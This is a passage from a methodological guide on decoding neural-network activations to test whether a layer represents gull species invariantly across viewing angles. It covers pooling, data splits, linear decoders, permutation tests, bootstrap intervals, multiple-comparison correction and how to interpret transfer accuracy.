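A decoder trained at 90 degrees on all four positions would rely on the last one, with a threshold of 6. At 270 degrees, that position contains 0 for both species, so the decoder labels every bird B and scores 50%. A decoder trained on the averages, with a threshold of 1.5, classifies every bird correctly at both angles. Both decoders are tested on the same network activations. The channel map is equivariant because the high value moves with the wingtip, and averaging discards its location. Some of the tolerance measured by the second decoder therefore comes from the researcher's pooling rather than from the feature.

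Sometimes the model does the averaging itself. According to *Wise-SrNet* (2021), most deep convolutional classifiers designed after VGG end with global average pooling, which would reduce a 7 × 7 × 2,048 output to 2,048 averages of 49 values each. *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017) lists robustness to input shifts as one of the advantages of this pooling. The final classifier in such a network receives only the averages, so any tolerance they provide is a property of the model. But averaging an intermediate layer adds a step that the model doesn't take there, so it's best to report results with and without it. If the full vector is too long, averaging each quarter of the grid separately preserves at least rough information about location.

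Averaging can also make transfer worse. If a gull covers 20 of the 49 positions side-on but only 10 when it faces the camera, a channel with a value of 1 at every gull position and 0 elsewhere will average 0.41 side-on and 0.20 facing. A threshold learned from side-on birds may be wrong for facing ones. Averaging only the positions that the bird covers avoids this problem but requires an outline of the bird in every image.

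Averaging also doesn't guarantee that location information is removed. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that networks can encode position in the pattern across channels, which survives when each map is averaged to one number. If one species tends to appear further left in its photographs, a decoder could still use that position to identify it after pooling.

### Which layers to sample

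Tolerance to changes in view can vary a great deal with depth, so researchers need activations from more than one layer. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas in macaque inferotemporal cortex* compared a network's responses to 25 faces in 8 views. In layers 3 to 5, images of different people in the same view produced similar responses, which indicates that most units there preferred a particular view. A researcher who sampled only those layers could easily underestimate how well later layers tolerate head rotation.

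For VGG-16, the researcher can reasonably sample the end of each of the five convolutional blocks and the fully connected layers. For a transformer, they can sample layers at regular depths and the final output. The last layer isn't necessarily the best, because training may have removed plumage details that didn't help with the model's original task. The researcher should either report every sampled layer or choose one using the training birds, because picking the layer with the highest test score would make the result look better than it is.

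### Scaling and dimension reduction

Some units have much larger activations than others and can dominate a decoder. Researchers therefore often standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They should calculate both numbers from the training images and apply them unchanged to the test images.

Standardising the test images separately from the training images can make a decoder transfer to a new orientation when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a unit has a value of 3 for species A and 1 for species B when the birds are side-on, but 7 and 5 when they face the camera. The side-on values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1 for training. Scaled the same way, the facing values become 5 and 3, and a decoder with a threshold of 0 labels both species A. If the researcher instead scales the facing values by their own mean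 of 6 and standard deviation of 1, they become 1 and −1, and the decoder labels both species correctly. Separate scaling can be useful for testing whether the species difference survives after the effect of orientation is removed, but it doesn't test whether the original decoder works at a new orientation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the vector by replacing the units with fewer directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The 180 training images in the joint hold-out can define at most 179 such directions, however many units the layer has. Here too, the researcher must fit the directions on the training images alone and refit them for every split, so that peculiarities of the test birds don't influence the numbers the decoder learns from.

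### Single units and whole layers

An invariant feature could be one unit or a combination of many, and testing for each can give opposite results. In the invented layers below, a decoder is trained on side-on birds and tested on birds facing the camera. When it uses both units, it weights each by half the difference between the two species' side-on values.

| Layer | A, side-on | B, side-on | A, facing | B, facing | Unit 1 alone | Unit 2 alone | Both units |
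|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, −2) | (2, −4) | (−2, 4) | (−4, 2) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Q | (1, 5) | (−1, −5) | (1, −5) | (−1, 5) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In layer P, turning the bird lowers unit 1 by 6 and raises unit 2 by 6, so neither unit alone identifies the species in both orientations. The changes cancel in their sum, which is always 2 for species A and −2 for species B. In layer Q, unit 1 separates the species and does not change when the bird turns. But unit 2 separates side-on birds five times as strongly, and the difference between species reverses when they turn, so a decoder that relies mostly on unit 2 misclassifies every facing bird.

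Searching through single units also turns up some that score well by chance. If 1,000 useless units each classified the 20 images of the joint test at random, about 21 would get at least 15 right. The researcher should therefore choose promising units using the training birds and use the test birds only to check them.

### A face network examined unit by unit

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) compared single units with a whole layer in an earlier generation of face-recognition network. They studied the 512-unit top layer of a 101-layer convolutional network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. They tested the network on 22,248 images of 3,531 people and measured how well the layer encoded identity, gender and viewpoint, meaning how far the head was turned from the front.

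To test identity, the team measured how similar the activation vectors of two images were. They summarised the results by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that two images of the same person are more similar than two images of different people, with chance at 0.5. They then repeated the comparison with random subsets of units, drawing 50 subsets of each size. The AUC was about 1.0 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4 and 0.72 with 2.

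Decoding gender and viewpoint required many more units. For both, the team used cross-exemplar decoding. They trained linear models on 3,231 people and tested them on the other 300, rotating the groups until everyone had been in the test set. Gender accuracy was 91.1% with the whole layer and fell steadily as the team removed units. Viewpoint estimates were within 7.35 degrees with the whole layer but no better than chance with 32 units, and accurate estimates required nearly half the layer.

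On average, differences between people explained 69.1% of the variation in a single unit's activations, while gender explained 0.45% and viewpoint 0.20%. The identity figure is somewhat inflated, because with only about six images per person, random numbers would give about 16% in this calculation, but that is not nearly enough to explain the gap. The units were also not copies of one another, since 95% of the correlations between pairs were weaker than 0.17.

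The same layer therefore contained two kinds of distributed code. Each unit carried a substantial and mostly different part of the information about identity, so a few random units were enough to recover it. Units carried very little information about gender and viewpoint individually, so only large groups were enough. Like gender, a gull species is a category with many members that a model may never have learned to name. If its code is similarly spread out, testing a handful of units could miss it. A researcher can check for this by repeating the cross-exemplar test with random subsets of 512, 256, 128 and fewer units.

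The network processed uncontrolled photographs, so the study doesn't show how well identity transferred from one specific view to another. The journal version, *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021), replicated the results in a second network. It also explains that each activation vector was the average of the vectors for the original image and its left-right mirror image. This averaging is common in face recognition, but in the gull test it would make the vectors at 90 and 270 degrees almost identical before they reached a decoder.

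*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to study VGG-16 and found a more prominent role for single units. Some units were selective for particular people and could also distinguish new faces. This selectivity is compatible with the 512-unit results, in which every unit separated identities to some extent. As Parde and colleagues point out, a unit that responds most strongly to a few people can still help to distinguish others through its weaker responses. Finding selective units therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the layer is irrelevant.

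### Directions in activation space

A linear decoder uses the labels to find a direction across a layer's units that separates the species. Other methods, such as PCA, find directions without labels. When Parde and colleagues applied PCA to the face layer, identity information lay mainly in the first 150 or so components, gender between about 150 and 200, and viewpoint after that, although every individual unit mixed all three. Keeping only the first 100 components would have preserved much of the identity information but lost most of the information about viewpoint. Dropping later components can also discard a small difference between gull species, so the researcher should check that accuracy doesn't depend heavily on the number of components kept.

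One explanation for such mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by using overlapping directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found evidence for it in an early layer of a convolutional network. They clustered activation vectors and treated each cluster centre as a direction. The five images that most strongly activated a direction tended to look more alike than the five that most strongly activated a single unit.

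A direction can be easier to interpret when the images that activate it most strongly look alike, but this similarity isn't evidence of invariance. If the top five images all show gulls from the side, the direction will score well on interpretability even if it can't identify gulls from the front. A direction that identifies gulls from every side may score worse because its top images look less alike.

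### Latents of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses activation vectors in terms of a larger set of features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into latents z, and its decoder reconstructs x from them:

z = σ(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets negative values to zero or keeps only the largest few. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping most latents at zero. This "decoder" reconstructs activations and is separate from the classifier that labels the gulls. For a layer with 1,000 units, an expansion factor of 8 gives 8,000 latents, of which perhaps 20 are active for a given image.

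*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's class tokens after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 and on its final output. It scored each unit or latent by the similarity of the images that activated it. The best original unit scored 0.01 at every depth, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in one standard type of autoencoder with no more latents than the layer had units. When 71 people judged which set of images was more focused on one concept, they agreed with the score 79.0% of the time.

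More recent work raises doubts about such scores. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that this score barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of autoencoder on three image models and found that common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with one another. The score also shares the weakness of the cluster test, since a latent active only for side-on gulls could score higher than one active for the same species at every angle.

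Klotz and colleagues compared latents directly with human annotations of bird photographs from CUB-200-2011, such as the pattern on the belly. Groups of up to three latents matched the annotations better than single latents did. But the groups did much worse than a linear decoder that used the original activation vector, so the latents captured only part of the available information. One reason is feature splitting, in which several latents each cover part of one concept.

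Splitting could make an invariant code look context-specific. In the invariant code from the earlier two-unit table, unit 1 gives the species and unit 2 is active only when the bird faces the camera. An autoencoder with one latent for each of the four combinations of species and view can reconstruct the activations for any image with a single active latent. If it used separate latents for species and for facing the camera, it would need two active latents whenever the bird faces the camera. Pressure to keep few latents active therefore favours the four combined latents, each of which is active at only one orientation.

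It is therefore safest to run the main test on the whole layer and use latents to investigate what the decoder found. The researcher should try small groups of latents as well as single ones, and select them using only the training birds. An untrained autoencoder is a useful comparison, because Klotz and colleagues found that its best matches also improved as the number of latents grew.

The autoencoder must also suit the activations it receives. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained its autoencoder on randomly sampled patch tokens, so the latents describe patches rather than whole images. To get one value per image, Chiaburu and colleagues take each latent's highest activation across all patches. Taking the maximum discards location just as averaging does, so any tolerance to a shift in the bird's position may again come from the pooling.

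## Training the decoder and judging its score

Once each of the 320 gull images has an activation vector, the researcher chooses which vectors will train the decoder and which will test it. The same layer can score very differently under different splits, so a score means little unless we know which split produced it. The researcher then has to work out how much of the score could be due to chance.

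### Four ways to split the images

An ordinary split ignores which bird and which angle an image shows:

1. Shuffle the 160 images of each species and deal them into five folds of 64, half from each species.
2. Train the decoder on four folds (256 images) and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until every fold has served as the test set, then average the five scores.

For a typical test image, the training set contains five or six other photographs of the same bird. A cross-exemplar split deals out birds instead of images:

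1. Divide the 40 birds into five groups of 8, with 4 of each species.
2. Train on every image of four groups (32 birds, 256 images) and test on every image of the fifth (8 birds, 64 images).
3. Repeat for each group and average.

A cross-orientation split holds out an angle, but every bird appears in both training and testing:

1. Set aside the 40 images at one yaw angle.
2. Train on the 280 images at the other seven angles and test on those 40.
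3. Repeat for each angle and average.

A joint hold-out combines the last two:

1. Choose one group of 8 birds and one angle.
2. Train on the other 32 birds at the other seven angles (224 images).
3. Test on the 8 images of the chosen birds at the chosen angle. Ignore the remaining 88 images, which are new in only one respect.
4. Repeat for all 40 combinations of group and angle, which tests the decoder on each of the 320 images exactly once.

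The ordinary and cross-exemplar splits both train on 256 images, so the gap between their scores shows how much the decoder gained from being tested on birds in its training set. The gap between the cross-exemplar and joint scores mostly shows how much a new angle lowers the score. The joint decoder also trains on 32 fewer images, but the researcher can remove this difference by discarding 32 images from the cross-exemplar training set.

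### The train-by-test matrix

A decoder might transfer perfectly between neighbouring angles but fail completely between front and rear, and an average over held-out angles can hide this difference. To measure transfer between each pair of angles, the researcher trains on one angle at a time and tests on every angle. This gives an 8 × 8 matrix with training angles as rows and test angles as columns. The 8 diagonal cells contain scores for training and testing on the same angle, and the 56 off-diagonal cells contain transfer scores.

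Each angle has 40 images, one per bird, so even an ordinary split within an angle is a cross-exemplar split. With five folds, the researcher trains each decoder on 32 birds at one angle, such as 0 degrees, and tests it on the other 8 birds at all eight angles. Five folds at each of the eight training angles make 40 decoders, which together fill all 64 cells, with 40 test images pooled in each cell.

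Using the same folds throughout makes every off-diagonal cell a joint hold-out, in which both the test birds and their angle are new to the decoder. Training the off-diagonal decoders on all 40 birds would still leave the test images unseen, because they are at another angle, but it would give those decoders more training data than the diagonal ones and test them on birds they had already seen.

The cells can then be grouped by the angle between training and test:

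| Angle between training and test | Cells | Near-mirror cells among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (diagonal) | 8 | none |
| 45° | 16 | none |
| 90° | 16 | 4 |
| 135° | 16 | none |
| 180° | 8 | 2 |

The 6 near-mirror cells need their own average.

*Fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system* (2016) used a matrix of this form, with moments in time instead of angles, for magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of the brain's magnetic field. It also trained decoders on actions seen from 0 or 90 degrees and tested them on the other view. Accuracy across views was lower than accuracy within one view, but did not rise significantly later. Studies of neurons often call such a score cross-condition generalization performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* treats a variable as "abstract" if its decoder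 works in conditions absent from training.

### Choosing a linear decoder

Common linear decoders all compute a weighted sum of the activations and differ only in how they choose the weights. The simplest uses the difference between the two species' mean activation vectors as its weights. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the same difference but gives less weight to directions in which birds of the same species vary a lot. Logistic regression converts the decision variable d into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and uses the weights that make the training labels most probable. A linear support vector machine (SVM) maximizes the gap between the species, so its boundary depends only on the images nearest the gap.

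With 32 training images and 1,000 units, all of these methods have far too many free parameters. Requiring d to equal exactly 1 for every image of species A and −1 for every image of B gives 32 equations, one per image, in 1,001 unknowns (the weights and the threshold). Unless some activation vectors are redundant (two identical images with different labels, for example), these equations have infinitely many solutions whatever the labels, so a perfect training score is guaranteed.

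Reducing the vectors with PCA stops a linear decoder from separating most arbitrary labellings only if few components remain. By Thomas Cover's 1965 counting formula, a linear decoder can separate every possible labelling of 32 images with 31 components, half of them with 15, and about 4% with 10. *Statistical Verification of Linear Classifiers* (2025) uses shuffled labels to estimate how likely such a separation is to arise by chance.

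Regularisation limits this freedom by penalising large weights. The decoder minimises

training error + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where a larger λ means smaller weights. LDA needs something similar just to run, because 32 images cannot show how 1,000 units vary together. Stopping the training early also limits the weights to some extent. Michalkiewicz and colleagues, for instance, trained their linear layer for a fixed 100 passes through the data.

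The usual way to choose λ is to hold out some of the training birds and keep the value that classifies them best. This may not be the best value for detecting a weak signal. In *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) simulated 40 samples with 23 measurements each. An SVM with a fixed, strong penalty detected a real difference between two groups more often than one with a penalty tuned for accuracy. But when they placed the difference along the directions in which the data varied least, unregularised tests did best because regularisation masked the signal. A small plumage difference could easily lie in such a direction, so it's sensible to choose two or three values of λ in advance and report the results for all of them.

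The test birds and test angles must not influence these choices. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, decoded camera direction from eight frozen vision models. The study split its 48 rendered scenes into 33 for training, 7 for validation and 8 for testing, keeping all views of a scene together. It used the validation scenes to choose the layer and penalty before testing any new camera path.

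### One training orientation or several

A decoder trained on birds at only one angle can't learn which units change when the birds turn. In the two-unit layer Q from the earlier table, a decoder trained on side-on birds relied on unit 2, whose species difference reversed when the birds turned. If the decoder were trained on both angles, unit 2's difference would cancel out and the decoder would use unit 1.

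Training on several angles therefore gives the decoder the best chance of finding a shared feature, as long as the test angle is new. If a decoder trained on one angle fails and one trained on seven succeeds, the layer probably contains a shared feature that is not the strongest one at any single angle. The researcher can also choose λ by holding out one of the seven training angles, which tunes the decoder for transfer to new angles.

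But seven angles also supply seven times as many images, 224 instead of 32. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, avoided this problem by training every linear decoder on 11,000 images. They tested networks on two objects, each seen in 12 ranges of viewpoint, and took the training images either from 11 ranges, with 1,000 images each, or from a single range. Decoders trained on 11 ranges matched or beat newborn chicks on the same task, and those trained on one range still did about as well as the chicks. Because the study used only two objects, it didn't test whether decoders generalize to new exemplars. For the gulls, the researcher can keep the total at 32 images by using one photograph of each training bird and spreading the photographs over the seven angles.

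Several training angles can also surround the test angle, which makes the task easier. Ding separated test cameras close to a training camera from those far from any. For the near cameras, the models' decoders were no better than a small network that used only measurements of the objects and their shadows. For the far cameras, that network's average error rose to 63 degrees, while the error stayed at 6 to 8 degrees for the decoders of seven of the eight models. In the gull set, holding out three consecutive angles and testing the middle one increases the distance to the nearest training view from 45 to 90 degrees.

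### Accuracy and area under the curve

Accuracy depends on the decoder's threshold as well as its weights. In the earlier scaling example, one unit had values of 3 for species A and 1 for species B in side-on birds, but 7 and 5 in facing birds. A decoder trained on side-on birds labels every facing bird A and scores 50%, even though its output is still higher for every facing A than for every facing B.

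The area under the curve (AUC) measures this ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen image of A has a higher decision variable than a randomly chosen image of B, which here is 1.0. High AUC with accuracy near 50% means that the species direction transferred but turning the bird shifted all the values. If AUC is also near 0.5, the decoder's direction doesn't separate the species at the new angle. An AUC well below 0.5, or accuracy well below 50%, means that the direction has reversed, as in layer Q. This reversal is evidence of a relationship between the two angles and shouldn't be reported as a simple failure.

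AUC also discards less information than accuracy. With 4 A and 4 B images in a test fold, accuracy moves in steps of 0.125, while AUC compares 16 pairs and moves in steps of 0.0625. Rosenblatt and colleagues say this coarseness is part of why accuracy is a weak test statistic. In brain scans of people who heard voices and other sounds, a conventional test for a difference between two groups found 1,232 informative regions, while a test based on SVM accuracy found 441. A group-difference test can show that the species differ at one angle, but it doesn't measure transfer.

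Decision variables from different folds come from different decoders, so their scales may not match. The researcher should calculate AUC within each fold and average the results, as *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* did for brain scans. The researcher should also calculate AUC separately for each test angle, because pooling the angles would let the shift between them affect the ranking again.

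### Chance level and shuffled labels

To find out how far above the chance level of 50% a useless decoder could score by luck, the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the analysis:

1. Reassign the species labels at random among the 40 birds, 20 to each species. All eight images of a bird receive the same new label.
2. Repeat the whole analysis, including scaling, PCA, the choice of λ and the training of every decoder.
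3. Record the score.
4. Do this R times and count the number b of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one.
5. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(R + 1).

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, and Rosenblatt and colleagues note that leaving it out makes the test slightly too lenient. The added 1 also limits how small p can be. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), none of the 201 shuffled scores for one dataset reached the real score, so p was 1/202, or 0.0050. For another dataset, 9 of 57 did, so p was 10/58, or 0.17. With 57 shuffles, p could not have been lower than 1/58, or 0.017.

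When shuffling the labels, the researcher has to give all images of the same bird the same label, because they show the same species. If the 320 images were shuffled separately, one gull could be labeled species A from the front and species B from behind. The shuffled scores would then vary only as much as scores for 320 unrelated images, and a lucky result would look significant. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) takes the same approach with language models. It holds out whole tasks, shuffles the category labels across tasks and retrains the decoder after each shuffle.

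In *Cross-modal searchlight classification*, Nastase, Halchenko and colleagues also recommend shuffling labels separately within each level of the condition that changes between training and testing. In the crossed gull set, every bird appears once at every angle, so relabeling all of a bird's images together does this automatically. With web photographs that each show a different bird, the researcher has to shuffle the labels within each angle.

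Shuffling the labels also exposes a weakness of the cross-orientation split. Suppose a layer encodes the identity of each bird from any side but has no feature for species. A decoder trained on shuffled labels at seven angles can learn which birds are labelled "A" and then classify the same birds correctly at the eighth. The shuffled scores might average 75% instead of 50%, in which case a score of 78% with the true labels would be poor evidence for a species feature. In the joint hold-out, the test birds are new, so shuffled scores centre on 50%.

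Simpler tests are less reliable. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* warns that cross-validated accuracies don't follow the binomial distribution, which describes independent trials such as coin tosses. In the five-fold gull analysis, any two training sets of 32 birds share 24, so the scores from different folds aren't independent. *EMFE* (2026), which classifies blood cells for signs of malaria, rejects a t-test across folds for this reason.

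### Uncertainty over birds

The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary if the researcher repeated the study with new birds. For an accuracy a and n independent images, it is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 60% accuracy, the answer depends heavily on the choice of n:

| What counts as independent | n | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 320 | 2.7 points | 54.6% to 65.4% |
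| Images of a bird with error correlation 0.5 | 71 | 5.8 points | 48.6% to 71.4% |
| Only the birds | 40 | 7.7 points | 44.8% to 75.2% |

A score of 60% is clearly above chance in the first row but could easily be luck in the last. The last row is the most cautious because it assumes that all eight images of a bird succeed or fail together. Under that assumption, the researcher would need about 96 birds for 60% to lie two standard errors above 50%. A single cell of the train-by-test matrix has only one image per bird, so its standard error is 7.7 points even without that assumption. Averaging all 56 off-diagonal cells gives 2,240 test results. Treating them as independent would shrink the standard error to about 1 point, but they still come from only 40 birds.

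A bootstrap avoids guessing the correlation. The researcher calculates each bird's score from the folds in which it was a test bird, then draws 20 birds of each species at random with replacement and averages their scores. Repeating the draw and the averaging thousands of times gives a range of averages, and the middle 95% form the interval. Ding resampled test scenes in the same way. It's important to resample the scores rather than retrain on the resampled birds, because a bird drawn twice could end up in both training and testing.

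This bootstrap treats the trained decoders as fixed, so its intervals are somewhat too narrow. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured this effect in simulations of a method for finding test questions in a language model's training data. When there was no real difference, a bootstrap over test items with a fixed decoder gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a shuffling test that retrained the decoder. For the gulls, shuffled labels are the better basis for a p-value, and the bootstrap is useful for showing roughly how large the uncertainty is.

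### Many cells, layers and seeds

If no off-diagonal cell contains a real effect, testing all 56 at the 5% level will produce 2.8 false alarms on average. Testing them in 12 layers means 672 tests and about 34 false alarms. The simplest remedy, Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. As a rough guide based on the binomial distribution, a single cell is significant if at least 26 of its 40 test images (65%) are classified correctly. With the correction for 672 tests, the minimum rises to 33 (82.5%). The researcher would also need at least 13,439 shuffles to get a p-value as small as the corrected level.

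Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because the same birds appear in every cell and neighbouring layers are similar. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review of decoding methods, describes an alternative. Each time the researcher shuffles the birds' labels, they recalculate all 672 cells with that shuffle and keep only the highest score. A cell's score with the true labels is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. Since the maxima come from the actual activations, they account for the similarity between cells. Running 1,000 shuffles means training 480,000 decoders, but each uses only 32 images.

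Planning one main comparison is even easier. The researcher might use the training birds to choose a layer, average that layer's off-diagonal cells, excluding the near-mirror ones, and test only that average. The rest of the matrix is then descriptive.

The result also varies with random seeds. One seed assigns the birds to folds, and a different division could change the result noticeably. Braun's method subtracts an estimated bias from its score, and this estimate varied so much with the random split that accounting for the variation raised one p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The researcher should repeat the five-fold division many times and average the results, for both the real and the shuffled labels.

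The network also has a seed, which sets its starting weights. Because a score from one downloaded network supports a claim only about that network, a claim about an architecture or training method needs several networks trained from different seeds. Pandey and colleagues trained three for each condition. The number of networks then limits the certainty of the claim, just as the number of birds does.

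### Why transfer can depend on direction

Training the decoder on side-on gulls and testing it on front-facing ones often gives a different score from the reverse. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed that this can happen even when the two conditions share exactly the same code.

One simulation modeled a brain region of 30 × 30 voxels, 392 of which carried information. Half of these responded with a strength of 1 to the first stimulus and 0.5 to the second, and the other half did the opposite. Two datasets used this pattern, with 16 trials per stimulus in each, and differed only in how much noise was added. When the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other, a decoder trained on the noisier dataset and tested on the cleaner one scored more than 10 points higher than a decoder trained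 and tested the other way around. Linear SVMs and LDA both showed this effect.

The result seems backwards, but a simplified model explains it. Suppose the decoder's weights are the difference between the species' mean vectors, its threshold is correct, and the species differ along the same direction at both angles. Let a be the spread among birds of one species in each unit at the training angle, divided by half the distance between the species means, and let b be the same ratio at the test angle. With N training images and p units whose variations are independent, accuracy is approximately

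Φ(1/√(b² + a²/N + p·a²b²/N))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The last term is the same in both directions, but b² counts in full while a² is divided by N. Averaging over the training images removes much of their variation, whereas the decoder has to classify each test image on its own.

For gulls, the "noise" is variation between birds. Take 32 training images and 20 units, with invented ratios of 0.5 side-on and 4 facing the camera:

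| | Test side-on | Test facing |
|---|---|---|
| Train side-on | 97% | 59% |
| Train facing | 71% | 53% |

Transfer is 12 points better from facing to side-on, although the species direction is identical.

Asymmetry can also arise when the informative voxels in one dataset are a subset of those in the other. In another set of simulations, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck found that training on the dataset with fewer informative voxels worked better. When it had only a fifth as many, this happened even with equal noise. For example, if facing gulls show only the head but side-on gulls show both head and wing, a decoder trained on facing birds must use the head, which also works side-on, whereas one trained on side-on birds may rely on the wing. Before arguing for this explanation, the researcher has to show that the birds vary about equally at the two angles.

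Nastase and colleagues describe a simple test for asymmetry that can also be applied to birds. For each bird, the researcher subtracts its score in one direction from its score in the other, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and checks whether the real average is unusually large. When they ran their version on brain data from hearing and vision, only 0.3% of the locations they searched showed asymmetry at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance.

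Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting the scores for both directions but basing the conclusion on the better one, especially if the researcher can predict which it will be. Without such a prediction, picking the better of two scores makes a high score by chance more likely. The researcher can correct for this by also taking the better score in every shuffle. *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* instead averages the two directions, and does the same for the shuffled results, which is simpler.

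### Telling a weak pattern from a different one

A low transfer score could mean that the species code changes with angle or just that it is hard to read at one of the angles. The same-angle scores on the diagonal of the matrix help to distinguish these cases because they set a rough upper limit on transfer. To test the gap between same-angle and transfer scores, the researcher can subtract each bird's transfer score from its same-angle score and bootstrap the differences.

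This ceiling is only approximate. In the invented table above, a decoder trained on side-on birds and tested on facing birds scores higher (59%) than one trained and tested on facing birds (53%), because side-on birds give the decoder more accurate weights. Many studies take the lower of the two same-condition scores as the level to expect from identical codes. Here that is 53%, so a code that changed considerably could still be judged identical.

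Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, propose a better reference. They replace accuracy with a measure of distance that has no upper limit, such as the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. For the gulls, the calculation at one angle would go as follows:

1. Split the birds into two halves, each with 10 of A and 10 of B.
2. In each half, subtract the mean vector of B from the mean vector of A.
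3. Rescale the two difference vectors by how much birds of the same species vary, taking account of correlations between units.
4. Multiply the two vectors unit by unit and add up the products.

Using separate halves keeps chance differences between birds from always adding to the distance. To measure transfer, the researcher takes one difference vector from each angle. The result is the same in either direction, so the asymmetry disappears.

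If the two difference vectors point in the same direction, the expected transfer value is the geometric mean of the two same-angle values, √(I₁ × I₂). In the invented gull example, the same-angle values are 16 side-on and 0.25 facing, so the expected value is √(16 × 0.25) = 2. A measured value of 2 would mean that the facing pattern is weak but points the same way. A value of 1, half the expected amount, would mean that the directions are 60 degrees apart. Both results are above 0.25, so they would both look like perfect transfer if compared with the smaller same-angle value. The geometric mean doesn't work for accuracy scores, because accuracy levels off near 100% and is not proportional to the distance between the species.

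Sandhaeger and Siegel applied the method to MEG recordings from 19 people who watched moving dots on the left or right of a screen. Decoding of the dots' contrast transferred significantly from one side to the other. Early in the trial, however, the transfer value was far below the expected value, so the significant result was weak evidence of a shared code. The transfer value later came close to the expected value but remained significantly below it throughout the trial.

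The reference is less reliable with small samples. With 20 birds of each species, the facing value of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.9 for a single split into halves, so the estimate could easily fall below zero, which would make the geometric mean undefined. Sandhaeger and Siegel also found that the expected value is too low when the signal is very weak. A transfer value significantly below the reference is good evidence that the codes differ, but a matching value can't prove that they are identical.

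## What successful transfer proves about invariance

Suppose a decoder trained on side-on gulls correctly labels 84% of new gulls that face the camera. This is far above chance, but the layer could still represent species very differently at the two angles. Accuracy can also be close to 50% when the representation has hardly changed.

### How far the species direction can turn

At each orientation, the activation vectors of species A scatter around one mean and those of species B around another. This scatter comes from differences between birds of the same species. For simplicity, assume that it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction for both species. Let s be the distance between the two means at the test orientation.

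The decoder's weights point from B's mean to A's mean at the training orientation. At the test orientation, the line between the means is at an angle θ to the weights. The decision variable reflects only the component of their separation s along the weights, which is s cos θ. Turning the birds may also move both means together, because activations change with orientation for reasons unrelated to species. Let b be the distance the midpoint between the means moves along the weights.

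On average, the decision variable is then (s cos θ)/2 + b for A and −(s cos θ)/2 + b for B. The decoder is right when it is positive for A and negative for B, so

accuracy = ½[Φ((s cos θ)/2 + b) + Φ((s cos θ)/2 − b)]

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. AUC measures only how the decoder ranks the birds, so b doesn't affect it:

AUC = Φ((s cos θ)/√2)

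With s = 4, the formulas give:

| Turn θ | Shift b | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| 45° | 0 | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 0 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 80° | 0 | 63.6% | 68.8% |
| 90° | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60° | 2 | 57.9% | 92.1% |
| 0° | 4 | 51.1% | 99.8% |

In a layer with two units, turning the birds 60 degrees from side-on could move species A's mean from (2, 0) to (1, 1.73) and species B's from (−2, 0) to (−1, −1.73). Unit 2, which contained no information about species when the birds were side-on, would then contain most of it. The decoder would still use only unit 1, where the separation between the means would have halved, and would reach 84.1% accuracy.

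By this measure, a code is tolerant when θ is below 45 degrees, because it is then closer to an unchanged code than to a perpendicular one. The code that gives 84.1% accuracy is therefore nearer the context-specific end. Above-chance accuracy shows only that θ is less than 90 degrees. When the categories are far apart, accuracy can stay even higher despite a large change in the code. With s = 6, a decoder still scores 93.3% when θ is 60 degrees.

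The last two rows show the opposite error. In the final row, the species direction hasn't turned, but the shift has pushed nearly every bird onto A's side of the threshold. A researcher who looked only at the 51.1% accuracy would report that transfer had failed.

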